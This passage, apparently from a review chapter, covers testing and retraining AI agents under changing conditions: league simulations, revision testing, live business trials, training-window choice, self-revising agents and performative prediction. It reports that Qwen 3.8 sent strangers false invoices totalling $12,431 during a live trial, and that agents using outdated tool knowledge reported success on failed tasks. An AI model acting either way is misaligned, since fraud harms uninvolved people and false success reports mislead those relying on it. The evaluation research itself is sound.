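In the solo version, each of the four highest-scoring runs eventually began winning the league every season and continued to the end. In the shared league, ten models won the title at least once, and the defending champion won again in only 2 of 19 seasons. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to rivals that adapt. But the language models were probably also better managers than the scripts, so some of the drop in scores may come from stronger opposition. Testing each model against saved copies of the others with fixed strategies would help separate the two causes. The shared league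 ran only once, so some of the changes in rank may also be due to luck.

The bidding records give more direct evidence of poor adaptation. The median model made 30 offers for every player it signed, even though each rejection raised the price. The best model needed 9 offers per signing, and a script that could see the hidden prices needed 1.

The length of the test also affected the result. In one of the solo worlds, the ranking after 5 years correlated at only 0.19 with the final ranking, and the model that led after both 5 and 10 years finished 12th.

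### Comparing revisions while opponents change

When opponents are learning too, an agent can improve its strategy and still earn less, because its opponents improved more. Its earnings before and after a revision therefore do not show whether the revision helped. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, propose a method for judging the revision itself. Each agent follows a short list of written rules, called skills, and all the agents revise their rules in rounds:

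1. A language model proposes four revisions of the agent's rules.
2. The method draws 64 test conditions for each revision. Each condition combines a set of opponents, saved from one of the last eight rounds, with a random seed that fixes the luck in the game.
3. The old and revised rules each play under every condition, and the method averages the difference in payoff.
4. The agent can adopt a revision only if its average gain is at least 0.005. If several qualify, the choice depends on their gains and on how much their text differs from the other agents' rules. If none qualifies, the agent keeps its old rules.
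5. All the agents adopt their chosen revisions at once, and the method saves the new set of opponents.

One test was an auction with four bidders, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose an item is worth 0.80 to the agent, whose old rule bids 90% of an item's value and whose revised rule bids 75%. If the highest opposing bid is 0.50, both rules win, but the old rule gains 0.08 and the revised rule gains 0.20. If the highest opposing bid is 0.65, the old rule still gains 0.08, but the revised rule loses the auction and gains nothing. Both rules face the same item values and opponents, so chance differences in these conditions cannot favour one rule over the other. In the experiment, this pairing halved the variance of the estimated gain, so about half as many games gave the same precision.

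Testing against several past sets of opponents guards against choosing a revision that works only because of a temporary pattern in how the latest opponents behave. But because the saved opponents do not learn, the test can show only whether the revision would have done better than the old rules against recent opponents. It cannot show how opponents will respond once the agent adopts the revision.

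Zhang, Xia and colleagues ran 20 trials of 15 rounds and compared their method with agents that revised their rules from feedback without testing the revisions. In this auction, if everyone bids 75% of an item's value, no bidder can gain by bidding differently. At the end, agents using the method were an average of 0.057 away from that rule, compared with 0.133 for the other agents. In a second game, where firms choose how much to produce, the distances were 0.065 with the method and 0.077 without it. In both games, the four agents together adopted fewer than one revision per round with the method, compared with about four without it.

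In the auction, the method mainly prevented agents from drifting away from a fairly good strategy. A rule that rejected every revision would also prevent drift, but the experiments did not include one. The fixed threshold of 0.005 is also small compared with the standard error of about 0.024 implied by the reported variance of the paired estimate. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe a stricter version that requires a larger gain when the estimate is noisier, which seems safer.

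### Limited live deployment

A live trial is the only test here that can reveal a reaction nobody thought to simulate. Its main weakness is that a small trial may not provoke the reaction that full deployment would. If the company installs its new spam filter on 1% of mailboxes and blocks the web host there, spammers lose only 0.4% of their messages, compared with 40% if it blocked the host everywhere, so they have little reason to move to another host. The company can widen the trial in stages, checking the catch rate at each stage, but each must last long enough for spammers to notice and respond.

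Short trials can also reward caution. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses. Each business had $1,000 in capital and ran for 77 hours from 30 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on profit, although it made no sales and lost an average of $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales but lost an average of about $203, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost about $256. These models are newer than those in the simulations above, but 77 hours is too short to show which model would have built a lasting business, or whether any of its strategies would have become less effective.

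Live trials can harm people who never agreed to take part. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had earned nothing. The trial did produce a real reaction to one agent's strategy, when Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked them. Qwen then turned to a worse strategy and sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

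Spending limits would not have prevented those invoices, so a live trial also needs limits on what the agent may do to other people. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Such rules protect the public, but the trial then cannot show how people would react to an agent that didn't have to follow them.

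## Choosing which past experience to train on

When a test shows that a strategy has stopped working, the usual response is to retrain it, which requires deciding how far back the training data should go. Including older records gives more data to average out noise, but those records may describe conditions that no longer exist.

### How far back to look

Suppose an agent estimates how much space a command frees today by averaging its last w records, a method called a sliding window. Each record equals the true amount at the time plus random noise with standard deviation s, and the true amount drifts by d from one record to the next.

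Averaging w independent records cuts the variance of the noise from s² to s²/w. But the records are about w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true amount by about dw/2. The expected squared error is the sum of the two effects:

error ≈ s²/w + (dw/2)²

The first term shrinks as the window grows and the second gets larger. The error is smallest where the derivative, −s²/w² + d²w/2, equals zero, which gives

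w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3)

With s = 1 and d = 0.02, the best window is the cube root of 5,000, or about 17 records.

| Window | Variance from noise | Squared lag | Typical error (square root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.45 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

A window of 100 is no better here than using the latest record alone. But the length only needs to be roughly right, since halving or doubling the best window raises the typical error by only 20% to 30%. If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be four times as long.

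In practice, nobody knows d. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) gives a method that chooses the window from the data. The paper uses it to estimate a model's current error, but it works for any average of bounded quantities. The method computes the average over every possible window, along with a margin for noise, and compares each window with all the shorter ones.

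Suppose the last 10 records average 4 GB with a margin of 1, and the last 100 average 7 GB with a margin of 0.3. The averages differ by 3, which is 1.7 more than the two margins combined, so the older records are probably out of date. The method adds this excess to the long window's margin, giving it a score of 2. The short window scores 1 if its average is consistent with those of all shorter windows, so the method uses the 10 records because their score is lower. Han and colleagues prove that the resulting error is as small as the best window could guarantee, up to constant and logarithmic factors. RAW-UCB also compares windows of every length, but it relies on rewards never rising.

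The best length for a training window after a sudden change depends on how much time has passed. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared windows of 100 to 2,000 records. The model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but eventually performed better. A long window hurts performance only while it still contains records from before the change. The final design therefore combined models with windows of different lengths.

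The formula also assumes that a record becomes less useful as it ages, which is wrong when conditions recur, as with seasonal demand. If the agent's own actions cause the drift, d depends on the strategy in use, so the window may need to change when the strategy does.

### Terese, Miri and Katalin

Dodgson and colleagues compared three rules for choosing training data. Their storage agent produced its own data, so each choice also affected the data that later versions could learn from.

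They started three lineages, named Terese, Miri and Katalin, from identical copies of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open language model. Each version worked until it had produced 4,500 rows of training data. The team then trained the next version, adding 500 rows of older question-and-answer data to help preserve general skills. They trained every version from the original model, so anything it had learned about freeing space came from the datasets chosen for it.

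Up to version 5, each lineage trained on all of its own earlier datasets. The rules differed from version 6:

- Terese continued to use all earlier datasets.
- Miri used the three most recent.
- Katalin used the three best-scoring.

The team then tested each version in three runs of 100 iterations that were not used for later training. The table shows the average share of the available space that each version freed, with 95% confidence intervals for the last version.

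| Version | Terese (all data) | Miri (latest three) | Katalin (best three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.128 | 0.062 | 0.089 |
| 8 | 0.132 | 0.087 | 0.114 |
| 11 | 0.137 | 0.083 | 0.105 |
| 12 | 0.147 | 0.092 | 0.058 |
| 13 | 0.166 ± 0.009 | 0.090 ± 0.019 | 0.057 ± 0.013 |

Dodgson and colleagues regard Miri as the breakthrough, because it improved without an ever-growing dataset. Miri's version 13 freed more than half as much space as Terese's while training on a quarter of the data. In their explanation, a strategy stays in Miri's data only if recent versions keep using it successfully, so training follows the environment as it changes. Katalin's data came from strategies that had peaked under earlier conditions, so training pulled the model towards past and present conditions at once, and it became unstable.

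### Did old data cause Katalin's collapse?

Terese's results are the first problem for this explanation. Terese trained on the oldest data of all, yet it did best in every version from the second onwards. By version 13, Miri's rule would have excluded nine of Terese's twelve datasets as too old. If data from conditions that no longer exist does serious harm, Terese's results should have shown some sign of it.

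The conditions also probably still existed, because the software kept replacing used-up systems with new ones that had the same underlying structure. The drift between versions in the window formula may therefore have been close to zero, in which case the best window is all the data. The situations in the data could still have shifted, because a more capable agent may spend more of its time in systems it has already partly emptied. The paper measures neither this shift nor temporal robustness.

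The list of datasets that Katalin used is even harder to reconcile with the explanation. Katalin and Miri used the same dataset numbers up to version 8 (each from its own lineage), and did so again at version 11. Katalin's fall came at version 12:

| Katalin version | Datasets used | Share of space freed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8, 9, 10 | 0.105 |
| 12 | 8, 10, 11 | 0.058 |
| 13 | 8, 10, 11 | 0.057 |

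Version 12 kept datasets 8 and 10 from version 11's training and replaced dataset 9 with dataset 11, the newest available. Version 11 had done fairly well. Miri's rule would have chosen datasets 9, 10 and 11, so the only difference was that version 12 used dataset 8 instead of 9. Perhaps datasets 8 and 11 conflicted in some way, but the collapse did not follow a return to much older data.

Versions 12 and 13 trained on the same three datasets, so version 13 was close to a repeat of version 12. Its poor result suggests that those datasets reliably produce a poor model. Dodgson and colleagues take the result as a sign of genuine divergence, but it is not evidence of a continuing decline.

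Katalin's rule is also unclear. The paper describes it variously as choosing the datasets with the highest rate of code that ran successfully, choosing those with the most space freed, and, in a formula, choosing the three best individual attempts. From version 10 on, the listed datasets match neither of the first two descriptions. Based on the published scores, the team would have chosen datasets 6, 8 and 10 for version 12 if it had ranked them by rate of successful code, or 4, 5 and 11 if it had ranked them by space freed. Either set would have tested the effect of old peaks better than the one the team used.

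Luck early in training may explain much of Terese's lead. At version 2, when each model had trained only on its lineage's first dataset, Terese already freed more than twice as much space as Katalin and almost four times as much as Miri. The gap between Terese and Miri was 0.066 at version 5 and 0.076 at version 13, so nearly all of it existed before their rules diverged. In a test on Windows-based systems, Terese's version 2 freed 13.7% of the space, already more than the 8.2% freed by Miri's version 13. Terese's version 13 freed 15.7%. Each rule had only one lineage, and the confidence intervals describe repeated tests of one model, so they do not account for this kind of luck.

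Terese's advantage could also come from having more data or keeping its early data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) trained generations of language models on text that included the output of earlier generations. Quality fell when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when the new text was added to it. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) describes the same pattern in the wider literature, where degradation stays bounded if data accumulate but can grow without limit if they are replaced.

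The comparison with Dodgson and colleagues' agent is loose. Their filter used information from outside the model, keeping attempts that had actually freed space, and Miri improved after it began discarding data. Terese may not have trained on all its data either, because the published settings include a limit of 17,000 examples and its full dataset had 60,000 rows by version 13. If the limit applied, later versions trained on less than a third of their data.

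### An experiment that would decide

A better experiment would start all the lineages from the same version 5 model and the same four datasets, so that early luck could not favour one rule. It would randomly assign several lineages to each rule. If the lineages started separately and varied as much as the three did at version 5, the experiment would need roughly 20 per rule to reliably detect a difference of 0.03 in the share of space freed. A shared starting point should reduce that number.

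Each rule should also supply the same amount of data. One group could train on the latest three datasets, another on the three that freed the most space, and a third on a sample of the same size from the whole history. A fourth group trained on all the data would show how much the amount of data matters.

Each rule needs testing both in an environment where the software keeps generating the same kind of system and in one where the systems change over time, for example with caches that refill more slowly in each version. If Dodgson and colleagues are right, recent data should have an advantage in the changing environment, and old peaks should do harm mainly there. If Katalin's rule also fails when the systems stay the same, the cause cannot be that old conditions have disappeared.

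As a first check that takes fewer resources, the team could rerun the successful code from Katalin's dataset 8 on newly generated systems. If it still freed as much space as before, that would show that the conditions it relied on still existed. The team could also retrain version 12 several times with dataset 9 in place of dataset 8, to see whether dataset 8 caused the fall.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

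Many agents now learn by revising their harness (the prompts, notes, skills and code around the model) instead of changing the model's weights. Text takes up little storage, so such an agent may have room to keep all its past experience instead of choosing what to store.

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three methods of this kind with Gemini 3.6 Flash. They built four streams of tasks, each with two to four blocks of 50 training tasks. One stream moved between databases, one changed the correct way of responding to users, one moved between quite different environments, and one combined these changes. They didn't tell the agent when a block ended. After each block, they froze the agent and tested it on separate tasks from every block in the stream, including blocks it hadn't trained on yet.

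ReasoningBank saves notes on each completed task and adds the most similar note to each new task. GEPA rewrites a shared section of the prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code, but it accepts an edit only if accuracy improves on the current block's tasks. The table gives averages over the four streams, in percentage points. Losses include drops both before a block's training begins and after it ends.

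| Method | Gain on a block's tasks after training on them | Loss on them while training on other blocks | Gain over the starting agent at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

GEPA both learned and lost the most, because it rewrote text that applied to every task. In the stream of databases, its accuracy on the first database rose by 7.5 points during the first block. By the end of the third block, rules from the first block had fallen from 100% to 40% of the shared section, and accuracy on the first database was 2 points lower than at the start.

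The stream that changed the correct response was harder still. In its first block, users left out necessary details, and the correct response was to ask for them. In the second, users gave all the details, and the correct response was to act at once. After the first block, GEPA's agent asked in 29.8% of the tasks with missing details, up from about 5%. After the second block, it asked in only 11.2% of them, and its accuracy gain on these tasks fell from 15.5 points to 2.5.

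ReasoningBank did not overwrite its notes, but its gain on the same tasks still fell from 12.5 points to 4.5. The two kinds of request were worded almost identically, and by the end the agent retrieved a note from the other block on 52% of the tasks that required a question, even though it still had the right notes.

In these streams, old experience remained valid. Asking for missing details was still correct whenever details were missing, so discarding the first block because of its age would have lost a useful lesson. The agent needed to know when each lesson applied. Mixing the tasks instead of presenting them in blocks did not solve this, and on the four-block stream it reduced GEPA's final gain from 5.8 points to 0.9.

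Each result seems to come from a single evolved agent, judging by published counts such as 119 questions in 400 attempts (50 tasks tried eight times each). Differences of a point or two may therefore be luck. The blocks also followed a fixed order whatever the agent did, so the experiment covers only changes the agent did not cause.

In *AgentStream*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison of five methods, using three models and three random task orders. They tested six benchmarks with a separate agent for each, one benchmark after another, or with all the tasks mixed together. In 44 of the 135 comparisons, the agent did worse than the same model with no accumulated experience. ACE, which puts its lessons directly into the prompt, gained 2.3 points with separate agents but lost 1.3 on mixed tasks. The three methods that retrieve only selected experience did best on mixed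 tasks. These results, like those of Chen and colleagues, support choosing experience to fit the task, although the average gains were small and one model, GPT-5.4, usually got worse.

Another approach is to make old lessons harder to overwrite. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, minimise the loss on new tasks plus a penalty for departing from what worked before:

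loss on new tasks + λ × departure from the previous version

A larger λ protects more of the old behaviour but leaves less freedom to learn. In a test by Yu and colleagues, an agent that already had a procedure for simple tasks revised it using complex ones. They implemented the penalty by restating the original goals, output rules and known errors to the model that made the revisions. With GPT-5.1 making the revisions, the final procedure solved 52.8% of the simple tasks with these reminders and 41.8% without them, and 33.4% of the complex tasks with them and 23.9% without. The penalty helps if the old tasks will return, but it slows correction if the old behaviour has become wrong.

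### Decline without any change in the world

An agent can get worse as its experience grows even if its environment stays the same. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without memory. They had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise those lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions in a single update, it still solved every puzzle.

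The solutions were correct and the puzzles had not changed, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that models merged lessons from unrelated problems and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated shopping task, lessons drawn from 8 examples raised the success rate from 20% to 64%, but lessons drawn from 128 examples brought it back down to 20%. Performance held up much better when the original records were kept. A prompt of limited length can't hold an ever-growing set of raw records, but having them allows an agent to rewrite a bad summary.

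Software errors can also look like forgetting. *SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) retested an agent on its 80 training tasks as it edited its own harness. The agent solved 34 tasks at the start, 6 after the fourth round of training and 43 at the end. The fall to 6 came mainly from a fault in how the edited code constructed messages, which the next round repaired. Someone who saw only the drop might have blamed old data and deleted it.

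The amount of experience per update also mattered. Accuracy on separate validation tasks rose by 17.1 points with updates every 20 tasks, but fell by 14.3 points with updates every 10 and by 17.1 points with updates every 80. Zheng and colleagues suggest that small batches contain too little evidence and large ones too much to analyse at once. These appear to be single runs, so they don't support 20 as a general recommendation.

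The falling score in Katalin's collapse is therefore not enough on its own to count as evidence of a changing environment, because conflicting examples or a fault in training could also cause it.

### When old experience becomes false

Experience of a tool that has since changed can be worse than none, whereas the window formula treats old records as slightly inaccurate. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail client, then silently changed one detail of the service and gave them a similar task. For example, they might rename a calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". An agent that had used the old calendar would write "attendees" again. The calendar would accept the request but store an event with no participants, and the agent would report success.

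Some changes altered only the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. When the documentation did not explain the meaning, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience, and 23% with outdated experience.

These figures imply that relying on experience starts to hurt when q, the chance that the tool has changed, exceeds about 48%. Above that point, an experienced agent's probability of success, 1 − 0.77q, falls below 0.63. Experience is less useful when the documentation is complete. Inexperienced agents then succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, so valid experience could improve success only slightly, while outdated experience still reduced it to between 26% and 49%.

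More experience made the problem worse, and announcing the update barely helped. Experienced agents rarely looked at the documentation before acting, and they were as confident in outdated experience as in valid experience. Checking the stored result after each action worked, but it took more than twice as many model calls.

Age is a poor guide to which experience is out of date, because one tool may change overnight while another stays the same for years. *GLOVE* (2026) proposes comparing retrieved memories with what the agent now observes, and removing or revising those that new evidence repeatedly contradicts. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) separates storing a record from using it. A record of someone's former job could mislead an agent asked where they work now, but the agent needs it to say where they worked before. If an earlier condition may return, leaving records of it out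 of the current training data is safer than deleting them.

A storage agent's developers could apply both ideas before each retraining. They would keep every past attempt in an archive, rerun a sample of the old code on newly generated systems, and train only on the kinds of attempt that still free space. The reruns would measure temporal robustness at one later date if they start from systems in the state the agent will face, not from freshly filled caches.

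## Retraining when each deployment changes the data

Retraining on recent experience helps only until the new version is deployed, because deployment can change the data again. The cycle may settle, swing back and forth or get steadily worse. Even if it settles, the resulting strategy may not be the best one available.

Suppose a seller brings q crates of fruit to market each week. Growing them costs q²/2, so each extra crate costs more than the one before. At a fixed price of p per crate, the profit is pq − q²/2, which is highest when q equals p. But the seller is big enough to affect the price, which is 12 − q/2.

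Before the seller arrives the price is 12, so the seller brings 12 crates. The price falls to 6 and the profit is zero. From then on the seller retrains every week, by choosing the quantity that would have been best at last week's price:

| Week | Crates | Resulting price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 27 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8.25 | 33.75 |
| 5 | 8.25 | 7.875 | 30.94 |
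| In the long run | 8 | 8 | 32 |

At 8 crates the price is 8, so the seller has no reason to change. But profit is highest at 6 crates. With the price rule included, profit is (12 − q/2)q − q²/2 = 12q − q², which is 36 at q = 6. The seller reached 6 in week 2 but left it because, at a price of 9, it looked as if 9 crates would earn 40.5. They earned 27 because the extra crates lowered the price.

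### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general framework for such problems. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, performs an action instead of describing something.

When a developer deploys a model with parameters θ, the distribution map D gives the distribution D(θ) of the data that follow. In the example, θ is the quantity q, and D(q) always produces the price 12 − q/2. The seller's loss ℓ(z; θ) on a piece of data z is the profit with its sign reversed. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

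PR(θ) = 𝔼[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z ~ D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, as with 6 crates. The formula contains θ twice, because changing the model changes both its decisions and the data. Retraining ignores the effect on the data. It takes the data from the current model θ_t as given and chooses

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises 𝔼[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z ~ D(θ_t)

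A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same model, as with 8 crates.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains that a developer can check from a single deployment whether a model is stable, but not whether it is optimal. A seller who brings 8 crates and sees a price of 8 can work out that no other quantity would earn more at that price, so 8 is stable. But the seller would see the same thing in a market where the price is always 8, and there 8 crates would be optimal as well as stable. Telling the two markets apart requires prices at other quantities. In general, checking optimality requires comparing every model on the data that it would produce.

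The seller's records do show that 6 crates earned more than 8. Developers who record how well each version did in use, as well as how well it fitted its training data, can go back to an earlier version that did better. But one good week is weak evidence if results are noisy or outside conditions are changing.

A lower performative risk is not always what people want, either. In an example based on one by Perdomo and colleagues, predicting that an event has probability f makes its true probability 0.6 + 0.2f. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches how often the event then happens. The optimal prediction is 83%, although the event then happens only 77% of the time. Its squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the event less uncertain. If the event is a person's behaviour, the lower error comes from changing how that person behaves.

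The framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of what came before it. This assumption may hold for a market that clears every week, but it doesn't hold for a robot whose motors wear out.

### When retraining settles

The seller's distance from 8 crates halves each week because the price moves half as far as the quantity. If the price were 12 − 1.5q instead, the stable quantity would be 4.8 crates, but a seller who started nearby at 5 would bring 4.5 the next week, then 5.25, 4.1, 5.8 and 3.3. The distance from 4.8 would grow by half each week until the seller was alternating between 0 and 12 crates. If the price moved one for one with the quantity, the swings would stay the same size.

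Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

εβ/κ < 1

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum by at least κ, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data or the parameters. The ratio β/κ limits how far the best model moves when the data move by one unit. For the seller, β and κ are both 1 and ε is 1/2, so each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model.

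If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose each crate costs a flat 8 to grow, and the seller can bring at most 12. The seller's best response is to bring all 12 crates if the price is above 8 and none if it is below 8. The seller will alternate between the two forever. Perdomo and colleagues show that without curvature this can happen however weakly the data respond to each deployment.

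The condition also fails if the data change abruptly in response to small changes in the model. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change the outcome a lot. In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists in this case, so a model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 and is wrong every time.

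The theorem assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution D(θ). With a finite sample, Perdomo and colleagues need ε to be less than half the limit above, and the sample size in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of variables in the data.

They also show that a stable model is at most 2Lε/κ from an optimal one, where L is an upper limit on how quickly the loss changes with the data. The bound is useful when the data respond weakly to the model. For a seller who can bring up to 12 crates, the bound is 12, so it excludes no possible quantity, although the true distance is 2.

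### Policies that change rewards and dynamics

In reinforcement learning, a new policy can change both the rewards and the way that actions lead to new states. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the framework to this case. Let V(π | π′) be the expected total reward of policy π in the environment that results from deploying π′, with later rewards counting for less. Then:

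- π is stable if V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π) for every policy π′.
- π is optimal if V(π | π) ≥ V(π′ | π′) for every policy π′.

Their example has one state and two actions. If the policy takes action a with probability θ, a's reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ and b's is 0.5 + 0.2θ (0.2 is one of the values they allow). Always taking b is stable and earns 0.5 per step. Setting θ to 0.25 raises b's reward to 0.55 and lowers a's to 0.45, for an average of 0.525. But an agent that retrained on those rewards would stop taking a, and b's reward would fall back to 0.5.

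A small change in rewards can also make the best policy switch abruptly from one action to another, which is the same problem as with the flat cost per crate. To prevent this, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of d(s, a)², where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions, and these policies change more gradually as the environment changes.

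They prove that repeatedly finding the best penalised policy converges to one that is stable for the penalised objective, if the environment has finitely many states and actions and

λ > 12·S^{3/2}·(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transitions between states. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the penalty λ must be nearly 2 million. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so an agent with that penalty would spread its actions as evenly as it could and almost ignore the rewards.

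Much smaller penalties can work in practice. Mandal and colleagues tested a grid world in which one agent steers and others can override its moves. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, retraining settled when the other agents adjusted smoothly to the first agent's policy, but not when they responded very sharply.

They also prove that the result approaches the optimal policy as the sensitivities shrink to zero. This gives little indication of how much reward an agent gives up when it strongly affects its environment.

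### Environments that respond gradually

Markets and users often take time to adjust. Suppose the price each week moves only halfway from its last value towards 12 − q/2. A seller who brings 12 crates now earns 36 in the first week, as much as the best lasting quantity earns. If the seller keeps bringing 12, the profit halves every week, to 18, then 9, and so on towards zero, so a one-week trial would have been badly misleading.

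Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let each new environment depend on the current policy and on the previous environment. They assume that the influence of earlier environments fades, so that an environment under a constant policy settles into a state that doesn't depend on where it started. They compare three ways of retraining:

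- Repeated retraining updates the policy every round.
- Delayed retraining keeps each policy for several rounds and then trains on data from the last of them.
- Mixed delayed retraining also waits, but trains on data from all of those rounds, with more from the later ones.

All three converge to a stable policy if the number of states and actions is finite, the environment's response is limited and the penalty is large enough. With limited data, the deployed policy must also visit the parts of the environment that the next policy will need. Delayed retraining needs fewer updates than repeated retraining, but it may take more rounds in total. It can also use a smaller penalty when the environment depends only weakly on the current policy.

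Mixed retraining settled fastest in Rank and colleagues' grid-world experiments, probably because it used more data per update. In their main setting, it waited three rounds before each update and drew about 30%, 33% and 37% of its data from those rounds. The researchers measured each policy's distance from the final policies in the same run, so their results show how fast the methods settled, not which earned more reward.

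Without a penalty, waiting longer before retraining can be less stable. In the market where the price moves towards 12 − 1.5q, a seller who retrains every week sees the price move only halfway each time. The seller brings 12 crates, then 3, 5.25 and 4.69, and eventually settles at 4.8, because the price's slow movement dampens the swings. If the seller waits for the price to settle fully before each retraining, the growing swings return.

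### Searching for the optimal policy

A seller who brings 8 crates can find out that 8 is too many by trying nearby quantities and letting the price adjust. Retraining at a fixed price would never reveal this. Bringing 8.1 crates earns 31.59 and 7.9 earns 32.39, so the seller should bring fewer. Repeating the comparison at each new quantity leads to 6 crates.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into the first algorithm with a proof that it reaches a performatively optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. At each step, the algorithm:

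1. Makes many pairs of slightly altered policies, each pair differing from the current policy in opposite directions.
2. Estimates the value of each altered policy in the environment that this policy itself produces.
3. Uses the differences to estimate which direction raises the value fastest.
4. Moves the current policy a small distance that way.

The proof assumes that the environment's rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy, and that every policy visits every state at least a minimum amount. The objective includes a bonus for random behaviour, which must be large compared with how strongly the environment responds to the policy. If the bonus is too small, the algorithm may stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The best policy is defined as the one that maximises the objective with the bonus included, so it may not earn the most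 reward.

The number of policies to evaluate grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the allowed shortfall from the optimum. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes about 10,000 times as many evaluations, each in an environment that has adjusted to the altered policy. That is possible in a simulator but would rarely be possible with real customers. Chen and Huang tested the algorithm in a simulator and found that it did better than repeated retraining.

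### Mixing several models

When the data respond strongly to the deployed model, a single stable model may not exist. Even when one does, finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems that researchers believe has no efficient general solution. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids both obstacles by allowing a mixture, where the developer picks one of several models at random each time. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

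External regret is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best fixed model on the same data. Many standard learning algorithms keep the average regret per round close to zero for any sequence of data. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for any distribution map, if such an algorithm runs long enough, an equal mixture of all the models it deployed is close to stable.

Low regret leads to stability almost by definition. Low regret means that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that came in. Stability requires the same for the expected data, and chance differences between the actual and expected data average out over many rounds.

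Retraining on the latest data alone does not have low regret. In the example with the jump at 1/2, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 and have a squared error of 1 every time, while a constant prediction of 1/2 would have had an error of 1/4. Training on all past outcomes gives predictions of 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, which approach 1/2. In the market with the price 12 − 1.5q, a seller who starts with 6 crates and then sets the number of crates equal to the average past price brings 3, 5.25, 4.88 and 4.83 crates, and eventually settles at 4.8.

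Retraining on a sliding window that covers only the latest deployment can make a model overreact to the effects of its previous version. This is a reason to keep older data even if past conditions never return.

The theorem requires an algorithm with low regret, which in practice means a loss that is convex in the model's parameters (a line segment between any two points on its graph lies on or above the graph). The gap to stability after T rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T if the convex loss is also strongly curved, and in proportion to 1/√T otherwise. The loss of a neural network generally isn't convex in its parameters.

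Stability can still be a poor goal. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. They also extend their theorem to environments that depend on every earlier model, where the guarantee can be especially weak. The robot that always runs is an example. On any given day, running earns more than walking would with the same motors, so the robot has no external regret and counts as stable. But over 100 days it earns far less than the best schedule would, and policy regret would count that loss.

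### Reaching stability in fewer deployments

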